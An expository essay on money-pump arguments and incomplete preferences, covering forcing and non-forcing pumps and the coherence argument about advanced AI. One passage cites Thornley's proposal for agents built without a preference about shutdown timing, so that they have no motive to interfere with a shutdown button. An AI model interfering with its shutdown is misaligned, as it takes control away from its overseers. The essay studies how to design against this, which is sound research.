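# Avoiding Money Pumps: Unexploitability, Opportunism and the Properties an Agent Needs for Both

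## Preferences, trades and decision trees

A money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been, even though the agent knew every offer in advance. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences. If a set of preferences can lead a well-informed agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, that counts as evidence against the preferences. The agent can be a person, a firm, a computer program or anything else that ranks options and chooses among them. Money pumps belong to the study of dynamic choice, which covers choices spread out over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve someone badly even when each choice looks sensible.

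The classic example involves a professor and a corrupt dean. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), there are three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But the professor prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. These preferences form a cycle. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The professor now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer and, by these preferences, has every reason to begin again.

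The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their version, a Mr. S. pays bribes of $25. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Davidson and colleagues also objected that whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another one, so he cannot use his preferences to choose. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, accordingly treats the lost money as only a symptom of the defect.

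The professor's willingness to pay follows from Gustafsson's assumption that anyone who prefers one option to another does so by some margin, and would therefore give up at least a tiny amount to get it. Without that assumption, an agent could escape every pump by refusing on principle to pay for trades. The payment can be anything the agent cares about, not just money.

### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

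The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", written ≿. From it come three ways in which two options can compare:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

For artificial agents, a definition based on behaviour is more convenient. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them. The agent could then be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and a choice between X and Y won't show which, because it has to pick one in either case.

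A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. A sweetening of an option is the same option made better in one respect the agent cares about, and a souring is the same option made worse in one respect the agent cares about. Most people are indifferent between two identical envelopes with three dollar bills in each, and would prefer whichever envelope got one more bill. In a choice between careers as an accountant and a clown, there are probably salaries at which a given person has no preference, and would still have none if the accountant's salary went up by a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

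From here on, we use one example, adapted from Thornley. An agent can end up with a Fabergé egg or with its long-lost wedding album, plus a little cash.

| Option | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| A+ | the egg and $11 |
| A | the egg and $10 |
| A− | the egg and $9 |
| B | the album and $10 |

The agent likes money, so A+ ≻ A ≻ A−. It has a gap between every egg option and every album option, so A+ ∥ B, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B.

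Had the agent been indifferent between A and B, the extra dollar in A+ would have made it prefer A+ to B, and the missing dollar in A− would have made it prefer B to A−. With a gap, neither change settles anything. The test is lopsided, which matters to anyone running it on a real agent. One sweetening that fails to produce a preference is enough to establish a gap. One sweetening that succeeds does not establish indifference, because a smaller one might have failed. (Nor does a gap have to survive every sweetening. The egg with a million dollars might well beat the album.)

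The distinction between indifference and gaps matters only because of this difference in behaviour. Gustafsson points out that if we only relabelled an orthodox agent's indifferences as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

### Trees and plans

A decision tree shows every choice the agent might face and every outcome it might reach. Squares are choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch. Circles are chance nodes, where an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. Each path ends in a final outcome. In the usual drawings of money pumps, going up at a square means accepting a trade and going down means refusing it.

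Here is a small tree without chance nodes. The agent holds A− (the egg and $9), and a dealer offers to exchange it for A. If the agent accepts, the trading ends, but if it refuses, the dealer will offer A+ instead.

```
node 1: the dealer offers A
 ├─ accept → A
 └─ refuse → node 2: the dealer offers A+
              ├─ accept → A+
              └─ refuse → A−
```

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines a plan as a specification of what to choose at each choice node that the agent can reach while following it. The dealer's tree contains three plans: accept at once, refuse and then accept, or refuse twice. A plan specifies slightly less than a full strategy. Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that a strategy assigns a move to every node, including nodes the agent will never reach if it follows the strategy. The tree has four strategies, because a strategy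 of accepting at once can prescribe either accepting or refusing at node 2.

We look for losses by comparing plans. An agent that refuses twice ends with A−, though another plan would have given it A+, which it strictly prefers. If a tree has chance nodes, each plan leads to a lottery over outcomes, so we compare lotteries.

The agent's preferences stay fixed while it moves through a decision tree. Several philosophers have objected that people may reasonably change their minds along the way. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't defend the original preferences, because if the agent has to abandon them to avoid a loss, the money-pump argument against them still succeeds.

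The other is the description of the outcomes, which must include everything the agent cares about. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences look circular, like the professor's, but Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If staying at home in a cowardly way and staying at home innocently are described as two outcomes, the circle disappears. There has to be some limit to this, since with enough redescription no pattern of preferences would count as circular. Anyone testing an agent should settle what the outcomes are before drawing the tree, rather than after seeing how the agent does.

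### Why the agent must know the whole tree

Suppose the agent in the dealer's tree doesn't know that a second offer is coming. It holds A−, the dealer offers A, and it accepts, as it should. It has now missed A+. Nothing is wrong with its preferences, which rank A+ above A and A above A−. It missed A+ because it lacked information, and that can happen to an agent whatever its preferences.

A money pump therefore has to be a tree that the agent knows in full before its first move. Rabinowicz states this condition in terms of the exploiter, who may be clever but must not know more than the agent. He also assumes that the agent is competent in logic and mathematics, for much the same reason. If the agent loses money because it cannot work through the tree, the loss is evidence about its reasoning, not its preferences.

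This condition rules out the dean's scheme as described. The professor in the story accepts each offer as if it were the last, but one who knew the dean's plan would foresee the loss.

### Reasoning backwards

The standard way to use knowledge of the tree is backward induction. The agent predicts what it would choose at the last node, uses that prediction to decide what to choose at the node before it, and continues back to the first node.

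At the last node of the dealer's tree, the agent chooses between A+ and A−. It prefers A+, so it predicts that it would accept the second offer. Refusing at node 1 would therefore get it A+, and accepting would get it A. It prefers A+, so it refuses. An agent that considered only the first offer would have accepted, because A is better than the A− it already holds.

The same method works on the dean's three offers if refusing any offer ends the bargaining and the bribes are too small to reverse any of the professor's preferences.

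1. At the third offer the professor would choose between the full professorship, having paid $60 in all, and the associate post, having paid $40. The professor prefers full to associate and would accept.
2. At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to the full professorship and a loss of $60. Refusing would leave the assistant post and a loss of $20. The professor prefers assistant to full and would refuse.
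3. At the first offer, accepting would therefore lead to the assistant post for $20, and refusing would leave the full professorship for nothing. The professor accepts.

So the professor pays one bribe, gets a contract they prefer to the one they had, and stops. Rabinowicz presents essentially this argument, which improves on an earlier one by Edward McClennen. The argument shows only that this tree fails to exploit the professor, and other trees do exploit agents with circular preferences even when they have foresight.

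A general defence of backward induction has to assume that the agent keeps trusting itself to choose rationally later on, even at nodes it could reach only by making a mistake. The dean's third offer is one such node, because the professor gets there only by accepting the second offer, which is a mistake according to backward induction. It is unclear why someone who has just made a mistake should expect to choose well next time. Rabinowicz concedes that the assumption is very strong, but he shows that a much weaker one is enough for trees in which every move that backward induction recommends ends the process. In those trees, the agent needs to trust itself only as long as it has made no irrational move. A money pump built that way is therefore harder to dismiss.

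Gaps cause a different difficulty. If the dealer's second offer is B instead of A+, the agent at node 2 chooses between B and A−, and it has a gap between them. It might take B, or it might keep A− after turning down A at node 1. Its preferences don't determine which, so at node 1 it has no firm prediction of its later choice to reason from.

### The axioms, and the one in dispute

The agent that money-pump arguments usually hold up as the model is one that obeys expected utility theory. Such an agent behaves as if it attached a number u(o), a utility, to each outcome o, and ranked lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. In symbols, X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o), where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such numbers exist:

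- Completeness: for any two options, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then the agent also prefers a lottery between X and some third option Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

The professor violates transitivity, while the agent with the egg and the album violates completeness, since neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds. Completeness is the axiom in dispute here.

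People have long doubted the completeness axiom, including some who built the theory. Robert Aumann, quoted in the introduction to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They proposed applying the axiom only to sets of options that the agent can compare. This keeps the theory tidy but is little help to an agent that has to choose between options it can't compare, such as the egg and the album.

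Gustafsson thinks that money pumps do establish completeness as a requirement of rationality, and his arguments for the other three axioms all assume it, directly or indirectly. If the argument for completeness fails, the others lose a premise they need. Thornley wants to create gaps on purpose. He proposes artificial agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they have no motive to interfere with the shutdown button. A useful agent with complete preferences could not be like this. Suppose it prefers making $2 before a late shutdown to making $1 before a late shutdown. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between an early shutdown and one of those two outcomes, but not both, because adding a dollar to one of two options it is indifferent between would make it prefer that option.

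Such an agent might still not be good at pursuing its goals. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen suggests that a competent agent plausibly must avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. Testing an agent against this condition means asking whether its preferences and its way of choosing could lead it to a sure loss in any decision tree it might face with full knowledge. The test should distinguish pumps that force the loss from those that only permit it.

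## Telling a forced loss from a permitted one

The simplest pump for a preferential gap takes two offers. The agent starts with A (the egg and $10). A dealer offers to swap A for B (the album and $10). If the agent accepts, the dealer offers to swap B for A− (the egg and $9).

```
node 1: the agent holds A; the dealer offers B
 ├─ refuse → A
 └─ accept → node 2: the dealer offers A−
              ├─ accept → A−
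              └─ refuse → B
```

Gustafsson, who credits the tree to Ruth Chang (1997), calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, so its preferences give it no reason to refuse either trade. If it makes both, it has paid a dollar for an egg it already owned. But its preferences gave it no reason to make the trades either, and refusing one of them would have saved the dollar.

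An agent indifferent between A and B would be safe here. It would prefer B to A−, so it would refuse the second trade even if it made the first, and it would end with A or B.

### Forcing and non-forcing set-ups

Gustafsson classifies a set-up by asking, at each step, whether it would be irrational for the agent to go along with the exploitation or irrational to decline.

- A set-up is forcing if declining would be irrational at every step.
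- It is permitting if the agent has rational permission to go along at every step.
- It is non-prohibiting if there is no step at which going along would be irrational.
- It is non-forcing if it is non-prohibiting and there is at least one step at which declining would not be irrational either.

Every forcing set-up is permitting, and every permitting set-up is non-prohibiting. A set-up can't exploit a rational agent whose preferences make going along irrational at even one step.

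The Single-Souring Money Pump is non-forcing, at least if an agent with a preferential gap between two options may choose either. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump is forcing, because an agent that has circular preferences and reasons backwards has to pay at the first offer.

Gustafsson distinguishes "permitting" from "non-prohibiting" because of his view of gaps. An agent that is indifferent between two options has permission to take either, but he thinks an agent with a gap between them has permission to take neither, even though taking either would not be irrational. The Single-Souring Money Pump is therefore non-prohibiting but not permitting. He adds that the difference doesn't matter for his argument. It matters even less to someone programming an agent, who only needs to know which options the agent's rule leaves open. We'll call an option "allowed" if taking it would not be irrational.

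An agent can face a non-forcing pump without having any gaps. Suppose the dean charges the professor only for the last of the three trades. The professor regards all three contracts as acceptable goals, and makes a fresh plan at each offer without asking whether they will stick to it. They may set out to get the associate post, which takes two trades. Once they have it, they can no longer get the full professorship for free, but they would rather pay $20 for it than keep the associate post. So they make the third trade, and have paid $20 for the contract they started with. Given these preferences, the professor had to make the last trade but could have declined the first.

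Gustafsson traces the distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps to a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza. The paper is about the small-improvement argument, an argument, based on the sweetening test, that rational agents can have preferential gaps.

### The same tree with a sweetening

If we replace A− in the tree with A+, the egg and $11, we get the single-sweetening tree.

```
node 1: the agent holds A; the dealer offers B
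 ├─ refuse → A
 └─ accept → node 2: the dealer offers A+
              ├─ accept → A+
              └─ refuse → B
```

Now the agent can go wrong by refusing. It has a gap between A and B, so it may turn down the first trade and keep A, even though it knew that two trades would get it A+, which it strictly prefers to A. It has missed a gain of one dollar, but it has lost nothing it had, and the dealer has made nothing.

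Both trees begin with a choice between keeping A and accepting B, but the safe choice is different in each. An agent that never trades across a gap is safe in the single-souring tree but misses the extra dollar in the single-sweetening tree. An agent that always trades across a gap gets that extra dollar but loses a dollar in the single-souring tree. A tester can therefore infer little about how an agent will handle one tree from how it handles the other.

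### Unexploitable, opportunistic, invulnerable

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen uses this distinction to define three properties of agents. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing money pumps, meaning that its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. It is invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic.

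An agent that tosses a coin whenever it faces a gap is not opportunistic, because it will sometimes end up with A− in the single-souring tree. This doesn't make it exploitable, because its preferences never required it to trade.

In the technical part of the same article, Petersen also defines opportunism as immunity to all non-forcing pumps, which are situations where a sure loss or a missed gain is permissible but not required. This definition is not equivalent to the first. Under the first, an opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss, so it is never forced to accept one. The first definition therefore makes opportunism imply unexploitability, as Petersen notes, and makes "invulnerable" mean the same as "opportunistic".

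The second definition doesn't have this consequence. Suppose the professor reasons backwards and settles any remaining choice by a fixed rule, such as always taking the more senior post. The professor then has exactly one allowed option at every node, so no loss is merely permissible for them. This makes them immune to every non-forcing pump, and they count as opportunistic on the second definition. But the Upfront Money Pump still forces them to pay, and anyone who tested them only against non-forcing pumps would miss this.

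We use the first definition. The second still helps divide up the work, because an agent immune to both forcing and non-forcing pumps also meets the first definition.

### How to classify a tree

The definitions lead to a procedure that works on any finite tree.

1. List the possible endings and how the agent compares each pair, including the gaps. Note what it would keep if it refused every offer.
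2. Start at the last choice nodes and mark every branch that the agent's preferences and its way of choosing allow. Then work back to node 1.
3. Trace every path from node 1 that uses only marked branches.
4. Compare the ending of each of these paths with all the endings that were available at node 1, including those the agent would never choose its way to. If the agent strictly prefers one of them, the path is faulty.
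5. If there are no faulty paths, the tree is harmless to this agent. If there is one, check whether the agent had to take every step along it. If it did, the tree is forcing. If it could have left the path by an allowed branch and avoided the fault, the tree is non-forcing.

Two marked branches that lead to the same loss do not count as a way out in step 5, because the agent goes along with the exploitation on both. In a tree with chance nodes, step 4 compares lotteries instead of single endings.

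If an agent may choose either way at a gap, all four branches of the single-souring tree are marked, and the tree's three paths end in A, A− and B. The path to A− is faulty because A was available, but the agent could have left that path at either node, so the tree is non-forcing. All four branches of the single-sweetening tree are also marked, but there the faulty path ends in A, which the agent reaches after a single refusal that it did not have to make.

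The marks in step 2 depend on both the agent's preferences and how it chooses. For example, Gustafsson describes a cautious form of backward induction that rules out a branch if it could lead to something worse than a possible result of the alternative, while the alternative could not lead to anything worse than a possible result of the branch. In the single-souring tree, the cautious agent refuses B, because accepting could lead to A−, which is worse than A, while refusing leads only to A, which is not worse than A− or B. In the single-sweetening tree, the agent accepts B, because refusing leads to A, which is worse than A+, while accepting leads to A+ or B, neither of which is worse than A.

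This agent has the same preferences as the coin-tosser, including the same gaps, but it has no faulty paths in either tree. (Gustafsson goes on to build a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump, for agents that use this kind of caution.) So a tester cannot classify a preference ranking as safe or unsafe in a given tree without also knowing how the agent chooses when its preferences don't settle the matter.

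Gustafsson mentions a related weakness of non-forcing pumps as arguments. The agent might follow some further requirement that rules out the losing path without conflicting with its preferences. This is possible because the agent was permitted to decline at some step on that path. A forcing pump has no such step, so the agent could escape only by changing its preferences or its way of choosing, or by acting against them.

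### What the dealer makes

Suppose the agent in the single-souring tree tosses a fair coin at each gap. Half the time it refuses the first offer. Otherwise it reaches node 2 and tosses again, which gives each of the other two endings a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼.

| Ending | Probability | What the dealer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | nothing |
| A− | ¼ | $1, in return for nothing |
| B | ¼ | the egg, in return for the album |

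The dealer collects a free dollar from one agent in four. From another one in four, he gets an egg in exchange for an album, a trade he may not want. If the egg is worth e dollars to him and the album a dollars, he makes an average of ¼(1 + e − a) dollars per agent. He loses money on average if he values the album at over a dollar more than the egg. If he values the egg much more than the album, he makes a good profit, but mostly from an ordinary exchange he could have proposed openly.

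Gustafsson finds non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes because the dealer risks merely swapping one thing for another, which need not benefit him or harm the agent.

This verdict applies to the tree as drawn, where the agent has one chance to accept each offer. A more patient dealer could repeat any offer the agent refuses. Suppose he offers the album up to five times and then, if the agent takes it, offers A− up to five times. An agent that tosses a coin each time will take the album with probability 1 − (½)⁵, or 31/32, and will then take A− with the same probability. So it ends up with A− about 94% of the time. The tree is still non-forcing, since the agent could have refused every offer. How likely the loss is in a non-forcing tree depends on how the agent picks among its allowed options and how often it has to pick.

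### Paying for what one had, or missing something better

An agent that ends with A− in the single-souring tree is worse off than if it had kept A, whereas an agent that ends with A in the single-sweetening tree has only missed something better. This distinction is separate from the one between forcing and non-forcing pumps, because it concerns what we compare the agent's final outcome with.

Gustafsson makes the comparison with walking away from every offer. Under his Principle of Unexploitability, an agent must not follow a plan that leads to X−, a soured version of X, if it knows the decision tree, prefers X to X−, and would keep X by walking away. The single-souring agent violates this principle if it makes both trades. The single-sweetening agent can't violate it by refusing, because refusing is walking away.

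The name of Gustafsson's principle makes it easy to confuse with Petersen's unexploitability. The principle forbids an agent to pay for something it could have kept, whether or not its preferences required the payment. Petersen's unexploitability requires only that the agent's preferences never force it to make such a payment. An agent that chooses by coin toss and pays the dealer a dollar for its own egg has therefore violated Gustafsson's principle, but may still be unexploitable in Petersen's sense.

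Some decision trees are harder to classify as forcing a loss or only permitting one. In the Three-Way Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from John Cantwell, an agent with circular preferences first picks one of three branches and then makes one more choice. Here is a version for the professor, who starts with the full professorship and prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full, in each case by more than $20.

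| Branch | The professor then chooses between | The professor takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full less $20, or associate | full less $20 |
| 2 | associate less $20, or assistant | associate less $20 |
| 3 | assistant less $20, or full | assistant less $20 |

The professor may pick any branch, but each one leaves them $20 short on a contract that another branch offered for free, so they are certain to miss a gain. They aren't certain to pay $20 for the full professorship they already had, because that happens only on branch 1. On branch 3, they end up with the assistant post less $20, which they prefer to the full professorship. Gustafsson concludes that the scheme doesn't work as exploitation, because the dean can't rely on the professor to pick branch 1 and might have to hand over a different contract to get the $20.

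The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson credits to Peter Hammond, raises the same difficulty for gaps. It needs one more option, B−, which is the album and $9. The agent prefers B to B− and has a gap between B− and A.

```
node 1
 ├─ up   → node 2: choose A− or B
 └─ down → node 3: choose B− or A
```

If the agent goes up, it might take A− when it could have had A by going down, and if it goes down, it might take B− when it could have had B by going up. The cautious form of backward induction doesn't settle the choice at node 1, because each branch could lead to something worse than a possible result of the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin at all three nodes reaches each ending a quarter of the time, so half the time it ends up with A− or B−, a dollar worse off than with an option it could have had. But if it started with A, only the ending A− means it has paid for what it already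 had. The endings B and B− leave it with an album instead of its egg. Gustafsson rejects this scheme for the same reason he rejects the Three-Way one.

Gustafsson considers the objection that it seems odd for an agent's rationality to depend on whether somebody else profits, since the agent with B− is missing a dollar whoever has it. He answers that if ending up with less than one could have had were a sign of irrationality, money-pump arguments would rule out preferences that are obviously fine.

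Gustafsson's example is an endless series of offers. The agent holds A, and an exploiter offers A+, then the same with more money, and so on without end. The agent can stop after any trade and keep its gains, but if it never stops, it has to give all the money back and pay a little extra. Wherever it stops, one more trade would have made it richer, so it can't avoid forgoing a sure benefit. Any agent that prefers more money to less would be in this position. He infers that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitability, not forgone benefits, as a sign of irrationality.

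The example works because there is no last offer, and this limits what it shows about opportunism as a standard. The trees in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* have finitely many nodes and so finitely many plans. If an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, then in any such tree at least one plan leads to a result that the agent doesn't rank below any other available result. By following that plan, the agent accepts no sure loss and misses no sure gain, so in finite trees it can always avoid the fault that Gustafsson's endless series makes unavoidable. The professor, however, ranks each of the Three-Way tree's six possible endings below another, counting the endings the professor would never choose, so no plan for that tree could make the professor opportunistic.

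## Which standard a capable agent needs

The standard of protection an agent needs depends on why its losses matter. Someone may design offers to take its money, or ordinary events may present a losing sequence of choices by chance. Some philosophers also treat the possible loss as a sign of irrationality, even if no such sequence ever comes up.

### An adversary who designs the offers

Suppose an agent that tosses a fair coin at every gap goes through the single-souring tree 1,000 times, starting each time with the egg and $10. It ends with A− in about a quarter of the runs, so its expected loss is 1,000 × ¼ × $1 = $250. The total is between about $223 and $277 roughly 95% of the time. But the dealer isn't guaranteed a profit, because he also swaps his album for the egg about 250 times. If the album is worth $3 more to him than the egg, those swaps cost him about $750, and he loses about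 $500 overall.

A forcing pump makes the agent pay every time. If the dean charges the professor $1 per round in the Upfront Money Pump, the professor pays exactly $1,000 over 1,000 rounds.

Most of this difference disappears if the dealer can make each offer up to five times. He then ends up with an unwanted egg only about 3% of the time.

| Scheme | Chance of a loss in each tree | Expected loss over 1,000 trees |
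|---|---|---|
| Single-souring tree, each offer made once | 25% | $250 |
| Single-souring tree, each offer made up to five times | 94% | $938 |
| Forcing pump with a price of $1 | 100% | $1,000 |

The dealer can also raise his price if the gap is wide enough. If the agent still has a gap between the album and an egg with only $5, he can charge $5 for the return trade, and the expected loss in the first row becomes $1,250.

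So Petersen's unexploitability is necessary against an adversary, but it isn't enough for an agent that picks at random. The agent should also never pay for something it could have kept, as Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability requires. An adversary gives it no reason to worry about missed gains. A dealer makes nothing when the agent turns down the first trade in the single-sweetening tree, so he has no reason to set up such a tree.

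It matters how likely such an adversary is, because immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no value, as Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. The exploiter may also have easier methods. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Coherent preferences don't protect against either method. But an adversary who does know an agent's preferences can target any weakness in them, and Bales notes that access to an AI system's source code might make this easier. An agent that will face such adversaries has a reason to be immune in every decision tree, including very contrived ones.

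### Losses that nobody designs

An agent can also come across a losing sequence by chance. A purchasing program might switch from one supplier to another that it can't compare with the first, and later pay a fee to switch back. If it could have foreseen both choices, it has gone through a single-souring tree that no dealer set up.

Chance also produces single-sweetening trees. The coin-tossing agent turns down the first trade in half of them and ends with A when it could have had A+. Over 1,000 such trees it misses out on about $500, twice what it loses in 1,000 single-souring trees. An agent that must do well in an ordinary environment therefore needs opportunism, which rules out missed gains as well as losses.

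But a capable agent needs opportunism only in the trees it is likely to meet. If one decision in a hundred opens a single-souring tree, the coin-tossing agent loses an average of $2.50 per thousand decisions. A designer might reasonably accept that loss if fixing it would cost more. Bales makes the same point about exploitable preferences in general. When there is no exploiter, the risk of loss justifies making an agent immune only to the kinds of loss that are likely to arise naturally.

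### Whether a permitted loss is irrational

A philosopher who uses a money pump to criticise preferences doesn't need the decision tree in which the agent loses to be common, or even real. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the method, which judges attitudes irrational because they lead to bad choices. Rabinowicz treats the clever bookie as a dramatic way of showing that the agent acts to its own guaranteed disadvantage.

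The argument from irrationality applies well to forcing pumps, because the agent's own preferences require the loss. It therefore supports unexploitability. It supports opportunism only if it is also irrational for an agent to accept a loss that its preferences merely permit.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* contains an argument that this need not be irrational. It starts from three principles, each of which looks plausible:

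- Comparative Money Pump Principle: where there is no risk, it is less rational to perform a sequence of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available sequence than to perform one without this defect.
- Sequence-Constituent Principle: if one sequence is more rational than another, there must be a difference in the rationality of the individual choices that make them up.
- Rationality-Availability Principle: where only the value of the options matters, one option is more rational than another only if a comparison of the options now available favours it.

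Two trees show that these principles contradict each other. In one, the agent chooses between A+ (the egg and $11) and B (the album and $10). If it takes B, it may then keep B or swap it for A (the egg and $10). Swapping would leave it with A when it could have had A+, so by the Comparative Money Pump Principle, taking B and then swapping is less rational than taking B and keeping it. Both sequences begin with the same choice, so by the Sequence-Constituent Principle, choosing B must be more rational than choosing A at the second choice.

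In the other tree, the agent chooses between A and the album with $11. If it takes A, it can then keep A or swap it for B. Swapping would leave it with the album and a dollar less than it could have had, so A must be more rational than B. But the agent's last choice is between A and B in both trees. According to the Rationality-Availability Principle, only the comparison between A and B can matter there, so A and B can't each be more rational than the other.

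The paper's solution is to give up the Comparative Money Pump Principle, on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Its main argument treats the agent at two times as two people. In the example, two parents with the egg-and-album preferences are choosing for their child. One parent picks the egg or the album, and the other decides whether to keep it or swap it for a soured version of what the first parent turned down. Neither parent can get a result they prefer by changing only their own choice, so neither has made a mistake, even if the child ends up with A− when it could have had A. Similarly, two players in the prisoner's dilemma can each choose rationally and end up with a result that is worse for both. The paper argues that if the parents aren't irrational, neither is a single agent who makes both choices.

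The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks. A player in that game does better by defecting whatever the other player does, and so loses something by cooperating, whereas the parents would lose nothing by agreeing in advance to keep whatever the first one picks. The paper excludes such agreements by assuming that the agent can't commit itself to later choices. It also grants that most people would advise the agent to pick one option and stick with it, advice that a designer can build in.

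Petersen's standard of competence matters here because an agent that pays a dollar for its own egg has needlessly lost something it wanted, whether or not any of its choices was irrational. A designer can accept everything in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* and still want an agent that keeps the dollar.

### From capability to coherence

A well-known argument in AI safety goes from this kind of competence to a prediction about advanced AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later developed it. Bales reconstructs it roughly as follows:

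1. If an agent violates any of the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation of this kind, because it would make them less competent.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Many versions of the argument support step 1 with "coherence theorems", which they say show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. The often-cited theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern links the four axioms to expected utility but doesn't concern dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes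 that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness in his derivation.

Without a theorem, step 1 has to rest on money-pump arguments, which make assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley rejects one of these assumptions in the argument for completeness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid losses by taking into account what it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

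He rejects step 1 because of continuity, for which Gustafsson provides only an "almost" money pump. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but would rather have Y for certain than accept any risk of Z, however small, for a chance of X. Let X− be X with a penny less, and suppose the agent still prefers X− to Y. Then for every probability p below 1:

X− ≻ Y ≻ (X with probability p, otherwise Z)

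The agent will therefore pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of Z, a 0.01% risk, or a one-in-a-trillion risk. It hasn't accepted a sure loss, because without the payment it might have ended up with Z, though paying may look foolish. Bales doubts that advanced AI would always avoid such payments. A system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would willingly pay.

Someone could repair the argument by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously. But the conclusion would still be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, because any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. Suppose a trading program's utility is 1 if it makes the trade a profit-maximising program would make when that trade is legal, or makes no trade when it is illegal. Otherwise its utility is 0. Both this program and one whose utility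 depends only on profit maximise utility, but the first never breaks the law for profit and the second might do so constantly.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, also warns that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs or goals. Predicting that advanced AI will be dangerous therefore requires arguments about which goals training is likely to produce and which systems companies will want to deploy, and decision theory alone doesn't settle either question.

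### Whether training would remove the weakness

Step 2 of the argument is a prediction, whereas money-pump arguments in philosophy usually aim to show what rationality requires. Training might leave an agent's irrational preferences in place because they never worsen its results there, and it might remove a habit that isn't irrational. Even if the coin-tossing agent does nothing wrong, an otherwise identical agent that always keeps A pays out $250 less over 1,000 single-souring trees. A developer who selects for results will tend to keep the second agent.

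The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make it capable, keeping the systems that perform best and using AI to improve them further. Bales accepts that this will probably make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will make them immune. He gives the example of company boards, which face strong competition and still decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has circular preferences, even though each member's may be transitive. Boards presumably keep voting because this weakness does them little harm, or because voting has advantages that outweigh it. Bales offers the example only as suggestive evidence.

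His main argument is that making preferences satisfy the axioms takes effort that could have gone into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximising expected utility over a sufficiently fine-grained description of the world is also computationally intractable, so a real system has to use a coarser description or an approximation.

Another problem arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the professor trains a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of the professor's preferences. If it prefers the full professorship to the assistant post, it will pay to get the full professorship. The professor prefers the assistant post, so would consider that payment worse than a waste of money. Making a successor immune to money pumps therefore isn't a clear improvement for an agent with circular preferences.

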